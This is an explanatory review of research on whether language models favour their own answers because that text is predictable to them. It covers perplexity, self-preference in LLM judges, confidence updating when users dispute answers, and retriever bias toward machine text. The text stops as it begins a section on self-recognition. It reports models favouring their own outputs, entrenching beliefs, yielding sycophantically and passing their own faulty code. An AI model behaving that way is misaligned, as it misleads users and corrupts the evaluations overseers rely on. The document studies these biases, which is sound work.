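# Do language models overrate their own answers because the text is familiar to them?

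## Perplexity, self-preference and what it means to be overconfident in a dispute

A large language model writes text by predicting it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can also score text that somebody else wrote. Developers use models this way as judges, showing them two answers and asking which is better. Several research groups have reported that these judges tend to favour answers they wrote themselves, which the groups call self-preference. One proposed cause is that a model's own text is unusually predictable to it. If that is right, self-preference could also occur in ordinary conversation, when a user disputes an answer and the model has to choose between its own words and the user's.

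For example, a user might ask a model whether Venice or Montreal is farther north. The model answers Venice (A), and the user replies that it's Montreal (B), which is correct by less than a tenth of a degree. The model now has to weigh whatever led it to A against the fact that a person who may know better has said B. It might stay with A for good reasons, or because A is in its usual phrasing or is its own answer, neither of which bears on where Montreal is. Telling these cases apart takes a little arithmetic.

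### Perplexity

At every step a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text so far. The probability it gave to the token that actually came next is the token probability. Perplexity (PPL) rolls the token probabilities of a whole text into one number:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(token) )

Here N is the number of tokens and the logarithm is natural. Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, interprets it as the average number of real choices the model has when it picks the next token. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 50,000. Dividing by N corrects for length, because longer texts have smaller total probabilities. Without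 it, *War and Peace* would look far more surprising than *The Little Prince* just because it is longer.

Here are two short sentences that might turn up in the dispute, with invented probabilities and one token per word.

| Sentence | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice is farther north | 0.70, 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 | −0.74 | 1.20 |
| Montreal sits higher up | 0.30, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 | −7.42 | 6.39 |

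Little of the gap between 1.20 and 6.39 reflects the model's doubt about Montreal. If the user's claim is put in the model's phrasing, "Montreal is farther north", with probabilities 0.30, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the perplexity is 1.49. Changing the city therefore raises the perplexity only from 1.20 to 1.49, and the odd phrasing accounts for nearly all the rest of the gap.

That calculation assumes that the later words keep their probabilities when the city changes, but in real models those probabilities can change too. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, compared pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few key words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". If only the grammar affected perplexity, the pronoun would account for the whole difference between the two sentences. The key words did not fully explain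 the difference in any of the four open-weight models tested, and on two grammar tasks they explained at most half of it. Perplexity is therefore an imprecise way to compare the claims in two rival answers, even when the answers differ in a single word.

### Why a model's own text is familiar to it

A model writes by drawing tokens from its own probabilities, so tokens to which it assigns high probability appear often in its text. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that the log-perplexity of a long text, measured by the model that generated it, settles close to the average entropy of the model's predictions, meaning its average uncertainty per token. The paper also shows, for simplified models that draw each token independently, that a long text from model A will very probably have a lower perplexity for A than for a different model B, because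 B assigns some of its probability to tokens that A seldom writes.

The theorem compares two models reading one text. It guarantees nothing about a judge, or a model in a dispute, which is one model reading two texts. A model set to write very randomly, for example, will produce text that is hard to predict even for itself. Measurements still suggest that a model's own text is more predictable to it. When Mudireddy and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on its own output, the log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted level, while a *Harper's Magazine* article and a text from ChatGPT o1 Pro both came out several standard deviations above it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) found that every model whose perplexity they could compute had lower average perplexity on its own chat responses than on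 those of other models. They also report that most of these judges favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than human raters did.

However, other text can be more predictable to a model than its own writing. Llama 3.1 8B's log-perplexity on excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* fell below the level that the theorem predicts for the model's own writing. Mudireddy and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the excerpts. "Familiar text" therefore means any text to which a given model assigns low perplexity, including text by a user who happens to write like the model.

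### Fluent explanations with improbable conclusions

A dispute is often about a single token, and perplexity gives that token a weight of only 1/N in a text of N tokens. Suppose the model backs up its answer with a 100-token explanation, giving 99 of the tokens a probability of 0.9 each and the token that states the conclusion a probability of 0.02. The explanation's perplexity is 1.15, compared with 1.11 if the conclusion had also had a probability of 0.9. In a four-token sentence with the other three tokens at 0.9, the same improbable token would raise the perplexity to 2.88.

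*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) examines an extreme case of this, using a task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones. The paper proves, for a wide class of language models, that if there is an endless string whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly and with certainty, then there are also longer and longer strings that it copies wrongly while the log-perplexity goes to zero. An experiment on Google's Gemma 3 4B compared a string of all zeros with one that was all zeros except for a one at the end. As the strings grew, their perplexities moved closer together, with some noise, while the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed. Copying bits is very different from arguing about geography, but perplexity averages over tokens in the same way in both.

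A text can have low perplexity even when it is off topic. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a system that should relay a sentence about the weather but instead delivers "A dog is sleeping on the sofa". That sentence can still have low perplexity because it is fluent.

### Four reasons for standing by an answer

When a model keeps A after an objection, at least four things could be responsible.

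A model is justified in standing by its answer, A, when it gave A a high probability to begin with, answers with that probability usually turn out to be true, and the user's objection is too weak to overturn it. This justification doesn't depend on how A is worded or who said it, so the model should be just as confident in A if it is rewritten in clumsy English and attributed to a stranger.

Paraphrasing an answer removes its familiar wording. If a model abandons its own answer after somebody paraphrases it awkwardly, or accepts a competing answer once that answer appears in the model's own style, then the phrasing partly explained its original preference.

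Recognised authorship requires that the model identify a text as its own, an ability researchers call self-recognition, and favour it for that reason. It usually occurs with familiar wording, since a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for it, but either can occur without the other. Another author's text may be just as predictable to the model and get no benefit from authorship, and a false label ("you wrote this") may lead the model to treat text quite unlike its own as something it wrote.

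A model may also favour an answer because it has already committed to it. Psychologists use the term choice-supportive bias when people grow more confident in an option because they chose it, without having learnt anything new. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), the whole answer was typically a letter, "a" or "b", and models were still more likely to keep it when they could see it. The effect disappeared when the experimenters attributed the letter to another model. A single letter has no style, so familiar wording is a poor explanation. But changing the attribution removed authorship and commitment together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. To separate them, an experimenter could show a model its own text in a fresh conversation, where it has committed to nothing, or write somebody else's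 answer into the model's earlier turn, where the model has apparently committed to words it never produced.

In an ordinary chat, four things tend to favor the model's own answer: the model assigns it a fairly high probability, it is in the model's style, the model wrote it, and it is the model's last turn in the conversation. Only justified confidence bears on whether Venice is farther north.

### When the probability of an answer is evidence

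A model should not ignore its own probabilities, because they can be good evidence of whether an answer is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They distinguish the probability of a meaning from the probability of a string. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three strings with one meaning, and the probability of that meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. To estimate it, they asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the responses by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among the questions where that share is 70%, the most common answer is right about 70% of the time.

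Models fresh from pretraining, which have learnt only to predict text, were well calibrated in this sense when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. The explanation lies in the training objective. A model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them could predict its training text better by shifting some probability away from its top answer whenever it is that confident. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell early on what kind of answer it is about to give. One step in this argument has a full proof and the others have weaker theoretical support, while more than 650 evaluations support the explanation as a whole.

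The models people argue with have usually had further training, and their calibration is worse. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many such models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered also worsened calibration on mathematics problems, in some cases making the model underconfident.

Written reasoning can also raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer. Once a model has written three paragraphs leading up to "Venice", the word "Venice" is nearly certain to come next, whether or not the paragraphs are any good. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. In one example from their study of models that answer questions about images, the correct length was 2 inches and the model said 3. Its confidence in the wrong figure rose sharply as its reasoning approached that answer, and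 ended higher than it had been without reasoning. Across their tests, reasoning usually improved accuracy but made the probability of the answer tokens a worse guide to which answers were right.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured this for mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B got 35% of a hard set of word problems right, but the confidence read off its answer tokens missed the actual accuracy by 0.62 on average, so most of those readings were close to certainty. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning, cut the error to 0.32. That geometric mean is one divided by the perplexity. Some of the improvement may come merely from this figure being lower, which reduces overconfidence everywhere. But the running average of the probabilities also tended to rise during responses that ended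 correctly and fall during those that ended in error, so low perplexity over a model's own working is weak evidence that the working is sound. Because low perplexity can reflect justified confidence as well as familiar wording, a correction that penalized every low-perplexity answer would discard real information.

### Why the answer must not count twice

Suppose the model's probability of 0.70 for Venice is well calibrated. It already reflects the evidence the model had. When the user objects, the model processes the conversation again, and the text now includes its own sentence, "Venice is farther north". That sentence adds no evidence about latitude. If the model treats it as an independent source that is right 70% of the time, the odds on Venice go from 7:3 to 49:9, which raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.84.

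Asking the model the same question several more times doesn't provide independent evidence either. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trivia questions, agreement between repeated answers was a poor substitute for confidence stated along with the answer, because separate attempts often repeated the same error. Welch and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement across ten sampled answers was among the most reliable signals they tried. The settings differ, and both results are compatible with treating agreement as an estimate of the probability the model assigned to the answer in the first place. Agreement can therefore make the 0.70 more precise, but it can't be multiplied into it as new evidence.

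Statisticians have a general test for this kind of mistake, the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply it to language models. Before new evidence arrives, a rational reasoner's expected future confidence equals its present confidence:

E[ change in confidence | present confidence = p ] = 0

Evidence will raise or lower confidence, but the direction should not be predictable from the starting level. He et al. tested for predictable changes in forecasting questions, disputed value questions and reviews of academic papers. They found that such changes were widespread and that models tended to move further towards their initial leaning, which they call belief entrenchment. A second model inferred these beliefs from the written output, so the finding concerns how confident the text sounds, which may differ from the underlying token probabilities.

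### The updating rule

For a question with two options, the whole dispute fits on one line. All the odds are for A against B:

posterior odds = prior odds × strength of the user's evidence × any unjustified bonus

The prior odds come from the model's confidence before the objection. With 0.70 on Venice they are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33.

The strength of the user's evidence is the probability that the user would say "Montreal" if Venice were the right answer, divided by the probability that the user would say it if Montreal were. For a user who is right 80% of the time, this ratio is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

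The bonus is whatever extra weight A gets from familiar wording, authorship or commitment. It ought to be 1.

Without a bonus, the posterior odds for Venice are 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.58/1.58 = 0.37, so the model should think Montreal more likely and change its answer. With an unjustified bonus of 3, the odds become 1.75 and the confidence 0.64, so the model wrongly stays with Venice. Any bonus above 1.71 has this effect, including the bonus of 2.33 that comes from counting the original 0.70 twice.

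The same numbers illustrate the martingale property. Before the user speaks, there is a 62% chance that the user will agree with the model, which would raise its confidence to 0.90, and a 38% chance that the user will object, which would lower it to 0.37. The average is 0.70, the same as the model's starting confidence. If the model applies the bonus of 3 in both cases, its confidence rises by 14 percentage points on average, merely from having the conversation.

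Kumaran and colleagues use the rule without the bonus as their ideal observer and compare models' actual confidence with it. They tell the model how accurate its adviser is, which sets the strength of the evidence. They take the prior from the probabilities of the answer letters, after rescaling the model's raw scores so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. Both numbers are harder to get in real conversations, where few users have a known accuracy. The rule also assumes that the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. If the user picked up "Montreal" from a website that was in the model's training data, the objection repeats information the 0.70 already reflects, so it should count for less. If the user gives the two latitudes, the objection should count for much more than 80%.

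A model's confidence is inflated if, after a dispute, it is more confident in its prior answer than its initial confidence and the new evidence justify. Keeping the answer doesn't by itself show inflation. If the user had been right only 60% of the time, the rule would have left Venice at 0.61, and keeping the answer would have been correct. Inflation is added during the dispute, so it also differs from a prior that was already too high. If answers that the model holds at 0.70 are right only half the time, the model was overconfident before anyone disagreed with it, and it can update correctly from there and still end up too sure.

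The bonus can also be below 1. This is one form of sycophancy, in which the model gives way because the user holds the view, largely regardless of the evidence. The two errors can also mask each other. If a model assumes that a user who is right 80% of the time is right 92% of the time, and also gives its own answer a bonus of 3, it puts the probability that its answer is correct at 0.38, very close to the correct 0.37.

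## Do judges prefer text with low perplexity?

Two papers from the first half of 2024 reported that judges overrate predictable text. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found this pattern in scores for grammar corrections and for descriptions generated from structured data, called it likelihood bias, and suggested that it might also explain self-preference. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found a similar preference in summary scores and called it familiarity bias. Later that year, Wataoka and colleagues released the first version of the study that most later work cites for the link between perplexity and self-preference.

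### Self-preference measured against human votes

The study uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better response. The dataset holds 33,000 dialogues, each with a question, two responses and a vote. Eight of the models that had written responses also served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six open models of the same period. A judge read the question and the two responses, labelled A and B, wrote an explanation and then gave its verdict. The researchers took the probabilities of the two letters at the point of the verdict and computed

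score of A = p(A) / ( p(A) + p(B) )

Judges often favour a response because of its position, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the two scores.

A judge that often picks its own responses may simply be a good writer. To allow for this, Wataoka and colleagues borrowed a definition from research on fair classifiers, equal opportunity. A hiring program satisfies it if, among the applicants who really are qualified, it accepts the same share from every group. In the judging experiment, a response counts as qualified if the human voter preferred it, and the two groups are the judge's own responses and everyone else's:

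bias = P( judge picks its own | human preferred it ) − P( judge picks the other | human preferred the other )

A score of 0 means the judge agrees with voters equally often whether they preferred its response or the other one. A judge that always picked its own response would score 1, and a negative score means the judge undervalues its own responses. GPT-4's verdicts on pairs that included one of its own responses were as follows.

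| | GPT-4 picked its own response | GPT-4 picked the other response |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferred GPT-4's response | 1,852 | 108 |
| Human preferred the other response | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes in its favour (0.9449) and with 118 of the 278 votes against it (0.4245). The difference of 0.520 is the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also showed clear bias. The differences for the other five judges were fairly close to zero, and three of them (oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b) had negative values.

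The 0.520 may overstate how much GPT-4 favours itself. Voters preferred GPT-4's response in 87.6% of these 2,238 pairs, and GPT-4 preferred it in 89.9%, only 2.3 percentage points more often. When one side wins nearly nine times out of ten, a judge that has correctly learnt which side is stronger will still get many of the exceptions wrong. A judge with no connection to GPT-4 would also have scored 0.520 if it had made the same picks. Later studies control for this by using other models' answers as a baseline, and in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeded that baseline.

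A human vote may reflect one person's taste. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 gave one after explaining that it couldn't see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5-Turbo just gave the list. The voter and GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own response. Neither response contains an error, so "bias" here means that GPT-4's preference differed from one voter's.

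### The perplexity test

Nobody told the judges which responses were theirs, so Wataoka and colleagues tested whether a property of the text, its perplexity, could produce self-preference without any knowledge of authorship.

For each pair of responses, the researchers computed the judge's perplexity on both, given the question, and sorted the pairs into bins by the difference. Within each bin, they compared how often the judge chose response A with how often human voters chose it. Predictable responses may really be better on average, in which case a good judge should prefer them too. It would count against a judge if its choices depended more on perplexity than the voters' choices did, as was the case for Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b.

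The researchers then separated the pairs that included one of the judge's own responses from the pairs written entirely by other models. If authorship itself mattered, a judge's own response should win more often than another model's response with the same perplexity advantage. For four of the six open judges, the two win rates were similar. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that the bias is essentially due to perplexity, not authorship.

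The data don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the test leaves out the judge with by far the largest self-preference. Only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B showed both clear self-preference and an excessive preference for predictable text. Oasst-pythia-12b doesn't fit the theory well. It overrated predictable text and had lower perplexity on its own responses, yet it undervalued those responses relative to the voters' judgments, so something else must have outweighed familiarity.

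These models are also old. Wataoka and colleagues ran a follow-up with Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, including Llama 3.1, and perplexity differences affected every model's judgments more than they affected human voters' judgments. The follow-up can't show that this preference for predictable text leads to self-preference, because the dataset has no human votes on responses by these models.

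Finally, the test is correlational, because nobody changed a response's perplexity to see whether the verdict would change. Low perplexity may go along with tidy structure, cautious wording or thoroughness, and a judge may give those qualities more weight than voters do, perhaps rightly.

### Self-preference at equal perplexity

Some of these problems go away when a program, rather than a voter, decides which answers are right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two benchmarks of this kind. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a script can check, such as "no commas". From LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, they used 177 problems with 5,685 tests. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged all the answers, including their own, by deciding only whether each answer met one criterion at a time. For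 example, a judge might decide whether a piece of code would pass a particular test.

The measure covers only criteria that an answer objectively fails. It is the share of these failures that a judge wrongly passes in its own answers, divided by the average share it wrongly passes in answers from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 77.8% of the tests that its own code failed (1,629 of 2,095), against an average of 57.9% for other families' code, a ratio of 1.34.

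The ratio can be misleading for good judges. GPT-5's ratio was 20, because it wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and only 1.9% of those from other model families. Maverick made far more mistakes about its own code but had a much lower ratio. GPT-5 also wrote the best code, so its remaining errors may be unusually hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how difficult the twelve judges found them, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and to zero in the easiest.

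To test familiarity, they computed the perplexity of all twelve models' answers under each of the nine judges with open weights. They divided the answers into four equal groups by perplexity, separately for each judge, and recalculated the ratio within each group. If judges favour their own answers only because those answers are predictable, the ratio should be about 1 among similarly predictable answers. The results below are for the lowest-perplexity quarter, which contained most of the judges' own answers.

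| Benchmark | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

HealthBench consists of medical conversations that no program can grade, so a majority vote of five large models stood in for the truth.

Pombal and colleagues take these numbers as evidence that self-preference persists when perplexity is held constant, but the support comes mostly from the code benchmark, LiveCodeBench. The HealthBench result is weak evidence either way, because the nine judges' ratios there average about 0.99 before matching, so there was hardly any self-preference to explain. On IFEval the average was about 1.11 before matching, and no self-preference remains in the lowest-perplexity quarter, as the familiarity theory predicts.

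Even within that quarter, the matching is rough, because a quarter of all answers covers a wide range of perplexity and a judge's own answers may cluster at the most predictable end. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable comparison. For example, one of the LiveCodeBench estimates for them is 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

Self-recognition separated the answers better. Pombal and colleagues asked the same nine judges whether they had written each answer, then grouped each judge's own answers by its reply. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78), and on IFEval (1.16 against 1.09) the intervals overlapped. These results don't establish that recognition causes the favouritism, because a judge may both pass and classify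 as its own any code that looks correct to it. Experiments with true and false author labels can examine this possibility more directly. The LiveCodeBench ratio also rose with length across all twelve judges, from 0.90 for a judge's shortest answers to 5.32 for its longest, perhaps because errors in long programs are harder to find.

### Preference for related models

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) removed authorship as a factor by never showing a judge its own text, so any favouritism would have to be towards a related model. Judges from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared responses to 194 prompts. Every judge compared every pair of families in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments.

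Awuni and colleagues measured this favouritism by comparing each judge's support for its own family's responses with the other three judges' support for the same responses. All four families got more support from their own judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would confuse favouritism with quality. Qwen's responses, for example, were the strongest in the panel, so even a fair judge would support them more. Scores from that comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's responses.

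Text from the same family was also much more predictable to the judges, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families.

Awuni and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much of the family preference is associated with this difference. With controls for quality, style and length, coming from a model in the judge's family multiplied a response's odds of winning by about 1.35 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.299). When they also controlled for the likelihood the judge assigned to each response, the multiplier fell to about 1.12 (a coefficient of 0.116). The coefficient shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant.

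The paper rightly warns against concluding that perplexity causes 61% of family preference. Coefficients in this type of regression can shift when a variable is added, even if that variable isn't responsible for the effect. Some third factor might make a related model's text both easier to predict and more attractive to the judge. The likelihoods also cover only the first 400 characters of each response.

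That third factor doesn't seem to be a difference in quality, at least not one that people can see. Two human annotators agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and adding their verdicts to the regression raised the family coefficient slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. The annotators agreed only moderately, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality. Perplexity also doesn't explain all bias when the two answers are in different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that a language bias remained between options with the same perplexity difference.

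### A causal argument from search engines

The best-known argument that perplexity itself changes a model's verdict comes from research on search. A dense retriever is a model that turns a query and a document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores the document's relevance by how well the two lists align. Many retrievers start as small language models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words. Earlier research found that retrievers often rank a passage higher after a large language model has rewritten it without changing its meaning. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, argue that perplexity is the cause.

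They first had Llama 2 rewrite human-written passages at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and lower temperatures gave more predictable rewrites. The retriever ANCE gave those rewrites higher relevance scores. Across temperatures, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. Human annotators found only small differences in quality between the versions.

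Because rewriting might still alter the meaning a little, Wang and colleagues added a statistical method, instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes the suspected cause and has no other route to the outcome. They chose the source of the passage, human or language model, and estimated the effect in two stages:

1. Predict each passage's perplexity from its source alone.
2. Use the predicted perplexity, in place of the real one, to explain the relevance score.

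The prediction doesn't depend on what an individual passage says, so differences in meaning between passages shouldn't distort the result. Because the instrument has only two values, the estimated effect is the difference in average relevance score between rewrites and originals, divided by the difference in their average perplexity. In an invented example, if rewrites have a perplexity 2 points lower than the originals and relevance scores 0.04 higher, the estimated effect is 0.04 / −2, or −0.02 per point of perplexity.

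The division attributes the entire difference in scores to perplexity, which is valid only if Llama's rewriting changes nothing else that affects the score. If perplexity had no effect and the retriever scored the rewrites higher because of their word choice, the same 0.04 difference in scores would still produce an estimate of −0.02.

The estimates are mixed. Wang and colleagues tested six retrievers on three datasets. Of the eighteen estimates, sixteen were negative, as their theory predicts, and ten were statistically significant. For the retriever ANCE, the effect was significant on only one dataset. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak but point out that search ranks passages, so even a small bonus can put one version of a passage above another.

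Their theoretical explanation concerns training. A retriever first learns to predict words and then to match queries with documents. Under certain conditions, Wang and colleagues prove that

slope of the matching loss = K × slope of the word-prediction loss

where both slopes are taken with respect to the document's embedding, entry by entry, and every entry of K is positive. A small change to any one entry of the embedding that makes the document more predictable therefore also makes it look more relevant. The proof replaces part of the network with a simpler linear operation. It also requires the averaged embeddings of a query and a relevant document to point in the same direction, and the word-prediction layer to go on fitting the rest of the model after the second stage of training. Real retrievers satisfy these conditions approximately at best.

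Wang and colleagues also propose correcting the bias by subtracting the estimated effect of perplexity from every relevance score. On a general search dataset, this changed BERT's bias towards rewrites from −23.7 to +5.9, a slight bias towards human text. For ANCE the correction overshot, moving the bias from −21.0 to +35.0. It mostly did little harm to search quality. However, its success isn't much evidence about the cause of the bias, because rewrites have lower perplexity than the originals, and a penalty on low perplexity will lower their ranking whatever made them rank highly.

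### What retrievers learn from their training data

Two papers from 2026 trace the bias to the examples that retrievers learn from. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, note that earlier studies had looked only at finished retrievers, nearly all of them trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and relevant passages. They tested retrievers before and after this training and found no consistent preference beforehand. For instance, before training on MS MARCO, the retriever Contriever favored human-written scientific passages over Llama 2's rewrites, with a top-position score of 27.7 for the human passages and 22.7 for the rewrites. After the training, the preference reversed, with 24.0 for the human passages and 31.0 for the rewrites.

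The preference changed with other training data. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written passages from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, human text won by 41.7 to 14.6. When they trained it on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages, the rewrites won by 36.7 to 22.1. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Wang and colleagues that the bias is inherent in retrievers built on language models.

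Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity pair by pair. They took a human-written passage and its rewrite, measured the retriever's own perplexity on both, and checked whether the more predictable version got the higher relevance score. For Contriever, it did in 42.2% of pairs of scientific passages before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. By then Contriever had acquired a preference for machine-written text, but within a pair it still tended to give the less predictable version the higher score. The perplexities may be noisy, because the researchers got them by attaching BERT's original word-prediction layer to the trained retriever, and the two may no longer fit together well. Noise would pull the agreement towards 50% but wouldn't by itself push it below.

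Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, explain how training could have this effect. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages also have lower perplexity than human-written ones. A retriever that learns to treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance will do slightly better in training, but will then rank machine-written text higher than its relevance justifies. Huang and colleagues trained three retrievers on MS MARCO, and all three shifted towards machine-written passages.

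On their account, predictability could still have a real effect, since a retriever that has learnt this shortcut does respond to fluent text. But the effect would depend on the training data, and perplexity would be only one of several surface features that contribute to it. The effect also looks small. Over 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was between −0.033 and −0.021, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. But those documents cover many topics, so differences in relevance would hide a modest preference that could still affect which of two versions of the same passage scores higher.

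Retrievers also differ greatly from judges. They are much smaller, they compare lists of numbers, and they never write a verdict. The research on search shows that training can produce a preference for predictable text, but it doesn't establish whether the training of chat models does so.

### Changing predictability without changing quality

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, studied that question directly. They used two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had published a version after each stage of training, from the raw model to the finished assistant. Each version wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

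Training clearly made the models' stories more predictable, but it barely changed how much the models preferred predictable stories when judging. Log-perplexity (average surprise per token), measured with the other family's raw model, was 7 to 9% lower for stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions than for those from the raw version, and 24 to 25% lower for stories from the trained Zephyr versions. When asked which story was better, the raw OLMo-2 mildly preferred the more predictable one, by about 2 percentage points on an average pair, and this preference was almost the same after training. The fully trained Zephyr leaned slightly towards the less predictable story, although the data are also compatible with no preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimate that training could have added at most about 5 points in favour of the predictable story, even for pairs that differed widely.

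The result covers only small models judging fiction written by other models. It also doesn't separate predictability from style, a problem the other studies share. Each pair compared stories from two different stages of training, and later stages wrote more predictably, so a judge that preferred predictable stories would have given much the same verdicts as one that preferred the later stages' style.

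The way around this is to take one writer and produce pairs of stories that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to do so with the finished Zephyr model, in three ways:

- **Asking for improbable stories.** They told the model to write something it would produce with a probability below 10%. The stories came out no less predictable than usual.
- **Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3.** This roughly doubled the perplexity. It also damaged the stories. In one of them a river appears on a map, then hasn't existed for centuries, and then someone must have erased it.
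- **Picking from ordinary stories.** They paired more and less predictable stories on the same prompt. The differences in perplexity were much smaller, and two of the four less predictable stories they read contained serious breaks in logic.

The two researchers scored the stories without knowing which were the less predictable ones, for which they had set a quality standard beforehand. Neither the stories sampled at a higher temperature nor the hand-picked ones met it. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they read. They never ran the judges on these pairs, since a judge might have chosen the more predictable story because it was better.

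Eight pairs and two readers are a small sample, but the failure matters for the earlier evidence. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges avoid high-perplexity responses more than voters do. Some of those responses may have had faults that the voters missed or forgave. The temperature experiment in *Perplexity Trap* is less exposed to this problem, because a model is less likely to become incoherent when rewriting a given passage than when inventing a story, and annotators checked the results. None of these studies tests judges on text whose predictability varies while its quality stays fixed, so it remains unsettled whether judges prefer low perplexity in itself.

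### How much perplexity could explain

Judges tend to prefer text they find predictable, and predictability probably accounts for a good part of their preference for text by related models. In the regression by Awuni and colleagues, controlling for likelihood reduced the advantage of a related response from 1.35 to 1.12. If familiarity caused the whole reduction, it would amount to a bonus of about 1.20 in the updating rule. In the dispute about Venice and Montreal, the model would wrongly stay with Venice only if the bonus exceeded 1.71, so a bonus of 1.20 would leave it a little too confident but would not stop it from changing its answer.

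That figure may be too low. The judges changed their choice in 55% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places, and Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties, which shrinks any measured preference. Among pairs where the judge made the same choice in both orders, the family advantage was about 21 percentage points instead of 6.7, although those pairs are a selected group. A model's own text may also be more familiar to it than a related model's. However, the story judges showed almost no preference for predictable text.

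A bonus of 1.12 for relatives remains after the adjustment for likelihood, as does the ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, where the judges compared answers of roughly similar perplexity. One reason perplexity might not account for everything is that a model may misunderstand a coding problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it later checks it. It would then pass its own faulty code, however predictable the text was.

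## Do models favour text because they recognise it as their own?

Recognition could explain some of the self-preference that perplexity doesn't, but only if models can identify their own text and doing so changes their verdicts. A label naming the author could also change a verdict, even if the model wouldn't have recognised the text without it.

### The news summary experiments

The best-known evidence for the recognition theory comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised the articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail.

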